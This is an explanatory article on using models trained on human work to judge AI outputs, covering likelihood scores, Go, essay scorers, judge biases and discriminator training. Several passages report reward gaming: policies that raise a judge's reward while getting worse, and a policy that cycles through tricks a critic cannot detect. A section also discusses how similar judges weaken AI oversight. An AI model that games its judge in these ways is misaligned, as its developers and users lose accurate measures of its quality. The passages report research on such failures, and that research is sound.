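# Judging AI outputs with models trained on human work

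## What a learned reference is and how it is built

A learned reference is a model that researchers train on human work and then use as the standard for scoring other outputs, usually those of an AI system. The human work may be stories, translations, chess moves, driving records or research papers. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit. Both stories in a pair answered the same writing prompt, and the one with more reader votes counted as better. The trained model read two stories and chose one, A or B. On 1,000 pairs of human stories outside its training set, its choice matched the readers' votes 79% of the time. The researchers then froze the model and used it to compare stories written by other language models, which had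 no Reddit votes.

Such a judge is attractive partly because it is cheaper than human experts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Reddit pairs, notes that expert judging of fiction against a structured rubric is reliable but expensive. Developers need many more verdicts for training. In a main training run by Raychev and colleagues, smaller judges that had learned from the large one compared two newly generated stories for each of about 90,000 prompts. At five minutes per pair, a person would have needed 7,500 hours.

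Human evaluators can also lack the expertise to judge an output. When a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, they may need a model's help to find the errors, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. Researchers think validating them could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes some of them as incomprehensible even to experts. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that a further proof, 1,147 pages long, went to a committee of five physicists who wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it.

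Mathematics has verifiers, which check correctness without relying on resemblance to human work. For example, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Short stories have no verifier, so in practice either human readers or a model must judge them.

### Human outputs and reception data

The simplest training data are human outputs alone, such as stories, moves or papers, with no record of how anyone received them. *UNION* (2020) describes a story judge that was trained without reader ratings to tell human-written stories from copies that the researchers had damaged automatically.

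Reception data add information about how people received each output, such as citations, grades, review scores or the Reddit votes. Human outputs alone show what people produce and how often, but not which of it is good. Reception data are more direct evidence of quality, though a vote count also reflects how many people saw the story. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of automatic story evaluation, concluded that closer agreement with human judgement requires training on human evaluations.

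Training sets often mix labels based on readers' judgments with labels based on authorship, and a good deal of guesswork goes into the labels. For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled roughly 100,000 pairs of stories to train a judge. In about 6,000 pairs, both stories were by humans, and the researchers labeled the more widely read one as better. In about 30,000, they paired a human story with a language model's rewrite of it and always labeled the human version as better, using authorship in place of a reader's judgment. They checked this assumption on 20 samples. A language model labeled most of the remaining pairs.

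The trained model has four main uses. As a probability score, it rates an output higher the more likely a human would have been to produce it. As a discriminator, it learns to tell human outputs from a system's outputs, and an output scores well when the model classifies it as human. As a predictor of reception, it estimates the votes, grade or citations that people would give an output. As a constraint, it penalizes departures from what humans would do, while a separate signal defines the goal.

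### An example with three answers

A toy example makes the basic terms exact. Suppose that a question has only three possible answers, and that their true quality is known.

| Answer | Share of human answers | Quality | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 5 | −0.51 |
| Weak | 39% | 3 | −0.94 |
| Rare | 1% | 9 | −4.61 |

Average human quality is 0.60 × 5 + 0.39 × 3 + 0.01 × 9 = 4.26. The best answer adds just 0.09 to that average because only 1% of people give it.

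A policy assigns a probability to each possible output. Any system being evaluated or trained counts as a policy. The humans in the table follow the policy 60/39/1. A system that gives the common and the rare answer a 50% chance each follows a different policy, with an average quality of 7.

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to an output. The last column of the table shows it, in natural logarithms, for a predictor that has learned the human shares exactly. Values closer to zero mean the output was more expected. For a text, the predictor gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and researchers usually average the logarithms so they can compare texts of different lengths. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) flips the sign and calls the result surprise. Short stories by two language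 models that had not yet been trained as assistants averaged 1.9 and 2.1 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) when a model from an unrelated family read them. A surprise of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for each token.

Length still affects the score after averaging, because the first tokens of any text are hard to predict without context, and in a short text they make up most of the average. One model in the same study answered a prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini dealt with this by placing the writing prompt before every story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

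Cross-entropy training, the usual way to obtain such a predictor, adjusts the model to lower its average surprise on human outputs. A predictor that starts by assigning each of the three answers a probability of one third has an average surprise of 1.10. As its probabilities approach 60, 39 and 1%, the average falls to 0.72, and no predictor can go lower because the human answers vary. The calculation doesn't take quality into account, so the result would be the same if the rare answer were worthless.

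Training also penalizes the predictor only slightly for getting the rare answer wrong. If it gave that answer a probability of 0.1% when the true share is 1%, and scaled up the other two to fill the gap, its average surprise would rise by only 0.014. But the log-likelihood of the rare answer would drop from −4.6 to −6.9. A learned reference can therefore look almost perfect on average and still be very inaccurate on unusual outputs.

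KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first policy's probability for an output to the second's, averaged over outputs drawn from the first policy. A policy that copies the humans has a divergence of 0 from them. One that always gives the common answer has a divergence of 0.51, one that splits evenly between common and rare has 1.86, and one that always gives the rare answer has 4.61. The divergence can change when the direction is reversed. It is infinite from the humans to the policy that always gives the common answer, because humans sometimes give answers that this policy never gives. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the new policy near a fixed reference policy. Yang and colleagues set out a standard form of this penalty.

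A reward model is a learned scorer that developers use to train a policy, making higher-scoring outputs more probable. If it scores the common answer 5, the weak answer 3 and the rare answer 2, training would favour the common answer and push the policy away from the rare one, even though the rare answer is the best.

### What a fair judge would do

A fair judge ranks outputs by quality, regardless of who made them or how familiar they are. In the example, it puts the rare answer first, the common one second and the weak one last, whether a person or a machine gave them. A fair judge may still give humans and machines different average scores, because their work may differ in quality. Fairness is also separate from the imitation ceiling, which is the limit that learning from human work may place on what a model can produce, reward or recognise.

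Quality is given in the example. For real stories and essays, researchers have to use the judgments of a panel of human readers as a proxy, and ideally the readers do not know who wrote each piece.

AI judges have shown authorship bias in both directions. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. The best existing judge picked the preferred story out of four 66.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Language models first voted on which story should count as preferred, and people then checked the result, so the reference answers may still reflect some of the models' preferences. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the opposite bias. Human markers gave physics essays by people and by AI systems nearly the same average, 66.2 and 66.4. AI markers gave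 the AI essays lower marks than the human ones and made larger errors when marking the AI essays.

The evidence on familiarity is also mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini review earlier work showing that language-model judges score easily predicted text higher than human raters do, a tendency now known as familiarity bias. In their own experiment, they followed two families of small models through successive stages of training and detected no growth in the preference for predictable stories, but with only ten prompts they could not rule out a shift of about five percentage points on the most unequal pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judge favoured stories by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they write. In all 60 pairs, the reasoning model's story was harder for a language model to predict. That counts against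 a simple preference for familiar text, but the less predictable stories may also have been better. Rewarding unpredictability for its own sake would be no fairer, since text that a model samples for its improbability is often incoherent.

A judge can be highly accurate on human outputs and still be unfair to machines. Consider the reward model that scores the three answers 5, 3 and 2. If we draw two human answers at random and keep only the pairs in which they differ, 96% of those pairs contain the common answer and the weak one. The reward model ranks these pairs correctly, so its measured accuracy on human work would be 96%. But when the same model judges the policy that splits evenly between the common and the rare answer, every differing pair contains those two answers, and the model ranks all of them wrongly. Its accuracy falls because the outputs have changed. This difference between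 the outputs a judge was trained on and those it has to judge is called distribution shift.

The same thing happened with real essays. E-rater, which the testing organisation ETS uses to score the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, was built around human essays and agrees well with human raters on them. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, ran it on 2,000 essays by ten language models of 2023 and 2024. Professional raters marked the same essays on the same scale from 0 to 6, without knowing that some came from AI. Essays by GPT-4o averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. For an early Llama model, the averages were 1.82 and 4.04. The raters gave 4 or higher to 1.5% of its essays, and e-rater did so for 78.5%.

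E-rater's bonus for machine essays ranged from 0.30 for Gemini to 2.22 for Llama. This variation changed the ranking of the machines, putting GPT-4o above Gemini, the reverse of the raters' order. Zhong and colleagues trace the error to the features that e-rater measures, including grammar, mechanics and word length. These are good enough signs of quality in human essays, but the machines wrote almost flawless sentences with little thought behind them. E-rater is much simpler than a language-model judge, and the essays are old by now, but any judge that relies on a sign of quality can make the same kind of error when a new kind of author produces the sign without the quality.

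Raychev and colleagues likewise say that their judge's 79% agreement shows how well it follows the votes on human stories, but not that its preferences are reliable on stories from a policy in training. Those stories also change as training proceeds, so checking the judge at the start would not show whether it is reliable at the end. Zhong and colleagues could measure e-rater's error because trained raters had also marked all 2,000 essays. A team that adopts a learned reference to save on raters will often have no human marks to compare it with.

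## Scoring an output by how likely a human was to produce it

The most direct way to use a learned reference is to ask how probable an output would be if a human were producing it. Researchers train a predictor on human outputs, feed it a new text, and add up the log-likelihoods of its tokens:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + log p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

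Suppose a model gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 50%, 20% and 1%. The sum of their natural logarithms is −0.69 − 1.61 − 4.61 = −6.91, and two thirds of it comes from the unusual third word. A board game move needs only one term.

The sum does not measure quality. In the example with three answers, the best one scores lowest, at −4.61 against −0.51 for the common answer. The score also favours monotony. A system that always gave the common answer would average −0.51 and so be rated more human than the people it copied, who average −0.72 because they sometimes give other answers.

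The example is deliberately harsh, since in practice outputs that no human would produce are usually bad, as a random string of words is. Whether likelihood is a usable score therefore depends on how often improbable outputs are good, and on what other ways there are to recognise the good ones. Go is a convenient test case because the result of the game can be used to check whether improbable moves were good.

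### Move 37

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, included a network that predicted human moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move in 57.0% of positions outside its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Small improvements in accuracy made the whole program much stronger. So at that level of play, the move a human was likely to make was, on average, a good one.

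In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators, and Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, which corresponds to a log-likelihood of −9.21. The company attributed the figure only to "our data", but it presumably came from the network trained on human games. Such a round number is best read as an order of magnitude.

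AlphaGo could choose the move because it used the human predictor to guide a search and judged the moves by other means. The search runs through thousands of imagined continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum of two quantities, an action value and a bonus. The action value is the average estimated result of the continuations that the program has already tried through that move. The bonus is proportional to

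p(move) / (1 + number of visits so far),

where p is the probability from the human predictor. A move that the predictor puts at 50% starts with a bonus 5,000 times as large as that of a 1-in-10,000 move. But after 4,999 visits to the popular move, its bonus has shrunk to the same size. If the action values are equal at that point, the search turns to the unpopular move. From then on, good results raise its action value, and a high action value brings more visits. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

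In the 2016 paper's version of AlphaGo, half of each estimate came from a value network, which had learned to predict the winner from games that AlphaGo played against itself. The other half came from quickly playing the game out to the end with a simple policy. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that this simple policy had also learned from human moves. From the published design, without a record of the search, Bailey infers that the high value of move 37 must have come from the value network. Bailey also found nothing in the 2016 paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move, so it might never have tried move 37 if the move's human probability had been low enough.

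AlphaGo's search used a network trained to predict human moves to suggest which moves to consider. Silver, Huang and colleagues also had a stronger network, refined through self-play, that beat the human predictor in more than 80% of games. But AlphaGo played better with the human predictor guiding its search, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. A model can therefore be good at suggesting options even if it is poor at choosing the best one.

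Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move of his own, the 78th. Google gave it the same probability, 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats both figures. A judge that scored moves by likelihood would have ranked these two moves, one by a machine and one by a human champion, among the worst in the match. Such scoring is therefore unfair to unusual outputs, whoever produces them. However, the two moves became famous because they worked, so they don't show how often a 1-in-10,000 move is good. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, and a strong human would almost never play most of them, usually for good reason.

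### AlphaGo Zero

A later experiment compared whole players instead of single moves. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, starting from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from amateur games on the same Go server. They then measured how often each network's top-ranked move was the one a professional had played. The human-trained network matched the professionals in 54.3% of positions, AlphaGo Zero in 49.0% after three days of training, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero in 51.3% after 40 days.

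But AlphaGo Zero was the better player, and it beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. A judge that ranked the two by their agreement with professionals would have put the weaker one first. The same judge would have ranked the two sizes of AlphaGo Zero correctly, since the larger, stronger one agreed with professionals slightly more often. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who had won the professionals' games. Its squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained player, according to the paper's results table, although a sentence in the paper's text has the reverse.

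The researchers rated the larger AlphaGo Zero against earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes, as a starting point | 4,858 |
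| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

Some of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero came from changes in network design, not from the absence of human games. A newer type of network was worth more than 600 points in a separate test, and merging the two networks into one was worth about another 600. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same type of network and the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It lost their match by 11 games to 89, though it also used some hand-built features that AlphaGo Zero did not. The relevant comparison for scoring is between identical networks, where the one that played more like humans played worse.

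### Likely text and good text

Text has no equivalent of winning a game, so researchers compare likelihood with readers' ratings. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 100 continuations with a wide range of log-likelihoods. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a total log-likelihood of −58.09, then fell. The researchers called this the likelihood trap.

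In the paper's examples, sensible text scored lower than repetition and higher than garbled text. One prompt began with a report on the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A sensible continuation about the team's players scored −74, and one that mostly repeated the prompt word for word scored −14. For another prompt, a string of garbled names scored −229, a sensible sentence −86 and a repetition −23. If these continuations were 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, the typical probability per token for the Falcons prompt was 63% in the repetition and about 8% in the sensible text.

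Among poor texts, quality and likelihood rise together because a language model gives low probability to broken grammar and words that do not fit. Once a text is fluent, making it more likely means making it more predictable, often by repeating what it has already said. Zhang and colleagues note that "I don't know" is usually a reasonable reply in conversation, but a chatbot that gives it every time is useless.

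The most likely text is also unlike human text for a mathematical reason. Suppose 100 people answer the question in the toy example, and we list their answers in order. The single most probable list consists of 100 common answers and has a log-likelihood of −51, but the chance of seeing it is below one in 10²². A realistic list contains about 60 common answers, 39 weak ones and one rare one, and its log-likelihood is about −72. Each such list is less probable than the all-common list, but there are vastly more of them. Similarly, a writer who chose the most likely next word every time would produce a text that hardly any human would write.

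*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) turned this into the hypothesis that human-like text should have a log-likelihood near the average the model expects of its own outputs, which is −72 per 100 answers in the toy example. The paper found that highly rated text, whether written by humans or machines, overwhelmingly fell near that average. This suggests that a better score would penalise text for being too predictable as well as too surprising. Such a score still couldn't distinguish move 37 from a blunder with the same probability.

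Excluding the most likely outputs does not make likelihood a reliable measure of quality either. Zhang and colleagues built a text generator that favoured likely sentences but discarded any that scored above the turning point, and it performed poorly compared with ordinary methods. They also found that fewer than 0.5% of the texts their model ordinarily produced scored above that point. A developer who checked likelihood against readers' ratings on ordinary samples could therefore miss the fall in ratings above the turning point, and discover it only after training a system to raise its likelihood score.

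The model in that study was GPT-2, from 2019, and repetition is no longer a typical failing of good systems. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) finds the same separation between likely and human text in newer models. It used five open models to predict each token in human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. In most positions, the human's choice was one of the model's top two predictions. But the average rank was between 50 and 155, because humans occasionally chose tokens far down the list. Nearly 19% of the human tokens were outside the model's ten most likely, and in a related analysis with GPT-2 these were disproportionately the words that carry the content.

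The models' ten most likely tokens held 82% of the probability on average, leaving 18% for all other tokens, which is close to the share of human choices that fell outside the top ten. So a good model can estimate how often people will use improbable words without being able to predict which ones. A low probability for a particular word is therefore weak evidence that the word is a bad choice, or even that a human didn't choose it.

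The difference is larger in professional fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, took short stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops, and had language models write their own next sentence at each point. The same model then scored how surprising its own sentence and the author's sentence were. Depending on the model, the author's sentence was typically 2.0 to 3.9 times as surprising. Some of that gap is expected, because a model's samples fit its own predictions, but Sui reports that it persisted when a separate model did the scoring. Training a model to follow instructions often widened the gap. In one small Gemma model from Google, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9, while in a Mistral model it barely changed. A likelihood judge built from any of these models would usually score the model's own sentence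 higher than the published author's.

Sui's data give little reason to reward surprise. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation between surprise and quality averaged 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences. Correlations of this size account for about 1% of the variation in quality ranks or less, although the paper's conclusion calls the link strong. In around a third of the comparisons on human text, quality peaked at a level of surprise well above average and then declined. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, so the study used one trained model in place of readers to test another. Zhang's raters compared text ranging from gibberish to repetition, while almost all of Sui's sentences were fluent. Likelihood can separate fluent text from broken text, but it is little help in judging which of two fluent texts is better.

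The score also depends on whose writing the predictor learned from. Developers filtered GPT-3's training data with a related kind of score, keeping web pages that resembled a reference collection of presumably good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tests a replica of that filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The researchers expected unequal treatment because schools in wealthier areas have more resources, so their students are more likely to write in the formal, professional style that such a filter tends to rate highly. An article in another style can be just as good and still get a lower score, because the reference collection contains fewer texts like it.

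### Familiar text and similar models

Many developers don't calculate likelihood. They ask a language model to grade an answer or to choose between two. The model's judgement can still depend on how predictable it finds the text, which is called familiarity bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found this bias whether or not the judges had written the texts, and concludes that judges favour their own work because it is familiar to them. The paper measures familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a text that averages 1.9 nats per token has a perplexity of about 6.7.

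Later evidence makes familiarity only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the explanation more directly, with nine judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, judges still favoured their own. The study's measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions. The study couldn't make a reliable comparison among less predictable answers because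 few of them were the judges' own.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour models that merely resemble them. They measured resemblance by how far two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy would lead us to expect:

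similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because good models often agree just by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly would agree about 81% of the time if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.47, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

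The experiment used 8,707 difficult questions, nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were to each other and how accurate each one was, without involving a judge. The judges saw only the free-text answers and marked each one right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, from Meta. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

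The correlation between the marks a judge gave and each model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because better models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, all nine of them statistically significant. The control isn't perfect, since a model may be better at free-text answers than its multiple-choice results suggest. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews the same problem in research on judges that prefer their own model family, where a simple comparison can confuse bias with a real difference in quality. Goel's result is more convincing than a simple comparison of preferences because the multiple-choice questions have correct answers.

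This bias can be more damaging than a preference for familiar wording. If two models have learned the same misconception, the one acting as judge may accept the other's error because it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, a stronger judge may share more errors with the system it evaluates. Judges may also reject an unusual correct answer, since few of them would have produced it.

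### When the aim is to predict people

Likelihood is a legitimate measure of how well a system predicts people. A chatbot that plays a customer in a training exercise, for example, should say what customers say, including when they are confused or rude.

For this purpose, researchers measure the probability that the system gives to things humans really said, rather than using a human predictor to score the system's outputs. In the toy example, a system that always gives the common answer now gets an average score of minus infinity, and only a system that matches the human proportions gets the best possible score. Too little or too much variety lowers the score.

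Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared this measure with a language-model judge. They trained a small Qwen model on everyday conversations to predict the next speaker's reply, either by rewarding replies that a judge considered similar in meaning to the real one and equally complete, or by raising the probability of the real reply. With each method, some versions of the model wrote out reasoning before replying. For these versions, an exact probability would have required averaging over every possible line of reasoning, so the researchers used a lower bound, the average log-likelihood of the real reply over the lines of reasoning that the model sampled.

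Two people then compared the model's replies with the human ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. A model whose replies were as good as the human ones would win half the time.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of real replies | Wins against the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
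| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood of real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's rewards rose throughout training, but the models became worse at predicting people and won no comparisons. Their replies were long, overeager and full of needless affirmations. Training on likelihood made the replies nearly as acceptable as the human ones. The comparison used only 100 conversations, so the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be chance, but both figures are too far above zero for chance to explain.

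Here, likelihood matched human readers' judgments because the goal was to sound like a person in an ordinary conversation. The two can differ when the goal is a good answer. A system that perfectly predicted the people in the toy example would give the best answer only 1% of the time.

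## Rewarding outputs that cannot be told apart from human ones

Developers can also have a discriminator estimate the probability that a person produced a policy's output, and use that estimate as the policy's reward. The policy then learns to produce outputs that pass for human. Researchers call this adversarial imitation because the policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator misclassifies its output as human.

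In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts. The discriminator gives each of these answers, and each human answer to the same prompts, a probability of being human. Training then adjusts the discriminator to give higher probabilities to the human answers and lower ones to the policy's, and adjusts the policy to produce more of the answers that the discriminator rated likely to be human. If the policy has learned to open every story with a storm, the discriminator soon learns to rate such openings as machine-written, and the policy loses reward until it stops opening every story that way. If the discriminator were not retrained, the policy could keep repeating whatever the discriminator overrated.

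Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of contest in 2014 for generating images, and Ho and Ermon extended it to sequences of decisions in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). According to *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that matching an expert's behaviour can replace a hand-designed reward. The method also avoids a weakness of training on likelihood. Such training teaches a model to continue text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, and small errors can compound. The discriminator evaluates the policy's own text, so it can penalise those errors.

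Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a blog post on Arbital that cites Goodfellow's work as recent. An evaluator guesses whether a human or an AI performed a task, and the AI earns a reward when the guess is wrong. Christiano was interested in the game for safety reasons. The AI is trained only to be mistaken for a person, not to bring about any result in the world. A catastrophic action would reveal it as an AI, since a human would be very unlikely to take one.

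### The ideal discriminator

The best possible discriminator follows a simple formula. Take a single answer, and let h be the probability that a person gives it and p the probability that the policy does. Let D be the discriminator's estimate that the answer is human. In training, the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and policy answers. It scores log D when the answer was human and log(1 − D) when it came from the policy. This answer therefore contributes to the average score in proportion to

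h × log D + p × log(1 − D).

The contribution is largest where its slope, h/D − p/(1 − D), equals zero. Solving for D gives

D = h / (h + p).

Counting gives the same result. In the example with three answers, 1% of people give the rare answer. Suppose a policy always gives it. In a sample of 1,000 human answers and 1,000 policy answers, about 10 of the rare answers come from people and 1,000 come from the policy. If we pick one of these 1,010 rare answers at random, the chance that a person gave it is 10/1,010, or about 0.01.

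The table applies the formula to four policies.

| Policy | D for common | D for weak | D for rare | Policy's average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as humans | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.26 |
| Always common | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.55 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 7 |
| Always rare | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 |

When the policy matches people exactly, h equals p for every answer, so an ideal discriminator gives each answer a score of one half. No policy can get a higher average score. This reward corrects one fault of likelihood, which gave its highest score to a system that always produced the common answer. That system now scores 0.38, while the other two answers score 1, so training pushes the policy towards more variety.

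But the four policies rank in reverse order of their quality. The policy that splits evenly between the common and rare answers would earn the most reward by switching to the weak answer, the worst of the three, because people give it 39% of the time and the policy never does.

The score also depends on which policy the discriminator trained against. The same rare answer gets 0.50 when the policy matches people and 0.01 when the policy always gives that answer. In the second case, a person who gave the rare answer would also get 0.01. This makes the score hard to defend as a grade for a single piece of work. Even a score of 0.50 is ambiguous, because a discriminator too weak to notice any difference would also end up giving 0.50.

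MAUVE, a measure that Pillutla and colleagues published in 2021, compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts. It groups similar texts into clusters and counts how many texts from each set fall into each cluster. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far each set's distribution is from mixtures of the two, and summarizes the results as a number between 0 and 1. The mixtures keep the divergence finite when one set contains a kind of text that the other lacks. The score is highest when the two sets have the same distribution, which is also the optimum of adversarial imitation. A machine that wrote only excellent texts of a kind people rarely write would therefore score badly.

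### When the policy cannot match people

In practice a policy may be unable to do what people do. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, gives the example of a robot that learns from a person how to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

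The robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Under the formula, a robot that always fails scores 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 0.05. One that always stacks the blocks slowly and successfully, which is what the person wants, scores 0 because the person never does this in the demonstrations. KL divergence leads to the same choice.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the human demonstrator adapt to the AI. The human must always complete the task but tries to do it in a way that the evaluator will mistake for the AI's. In the block example, the person would slow down until the robot could keep up. The method can then teach whatever both can do in the same way, which may be much less than either can do alone. Arbital gives the example of a human who can move only by walking and an AI that can move only by crawling, so they share no way of moving. The proposal also takes a lot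 of work and requires the human to understand what the evaluator detects. Recent work on language models instead uses fixed collections of demonstrations, so the demonstrators don't adapt to the policy.

### Escaping the Verifier

If expert answers are usually right and the policy's are often wrong, a discriminator could in principle learn to recognise wrong answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tests whether such a discriminator can replace a verifier. The discriminator, which the paper calls a critic, reads a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

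On the mathematical tasks, the critic received 1 point for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so picking an answer had the higher expected score only when the critic was more than 55% sure. The policy received 1 point when the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Comparing two answers helps because a critic that sees one answer at a time has less evidence for telling the policy's answers from the expert's as the policy improves. Eventually it can only guess, which makes the reward noisy.

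The experiments covered three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it could not solve. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 human-written poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem. The models in the table had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

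| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuned on expert answers | Trained against the critic | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, correct | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

Training against the critic did better on every task than fine-tuning on the expert answers, which raises their probability directly. On Countdown, it came close to training with a verifier. The poetry result is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 chose the winners and no human readers took part. The rewards also fluctuated during the poetry training.

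The trained critic could also judge between two machine answers, with no expert answer available. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy answer each DeepMath problem 16 times and used the critic to choose between answers in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Training the policy and critic against each other was easy to destabilize. Half of the critic's training pairs contained old answers by the policy. When the researchers removed them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and the critic ended up rating pairs as ties. On DeepMath, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

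### Keeping the critic from learning style

A discriminator is rewarded for telling two sources apart, so it uses whatever difference is easiest to detect. Experts and language models differ in phrasing, length and layout, which are much easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning. A month before *Escaping the Verifier*, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), which had a similar aim, tackled this problem by changing the labels instead of simply marking all expert work as good and all the policy's work as bad.

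Their good examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning in which the researchers inserted errors. Both groups contain text in the policy's style and in the expert's, so style alone no longer separates them.

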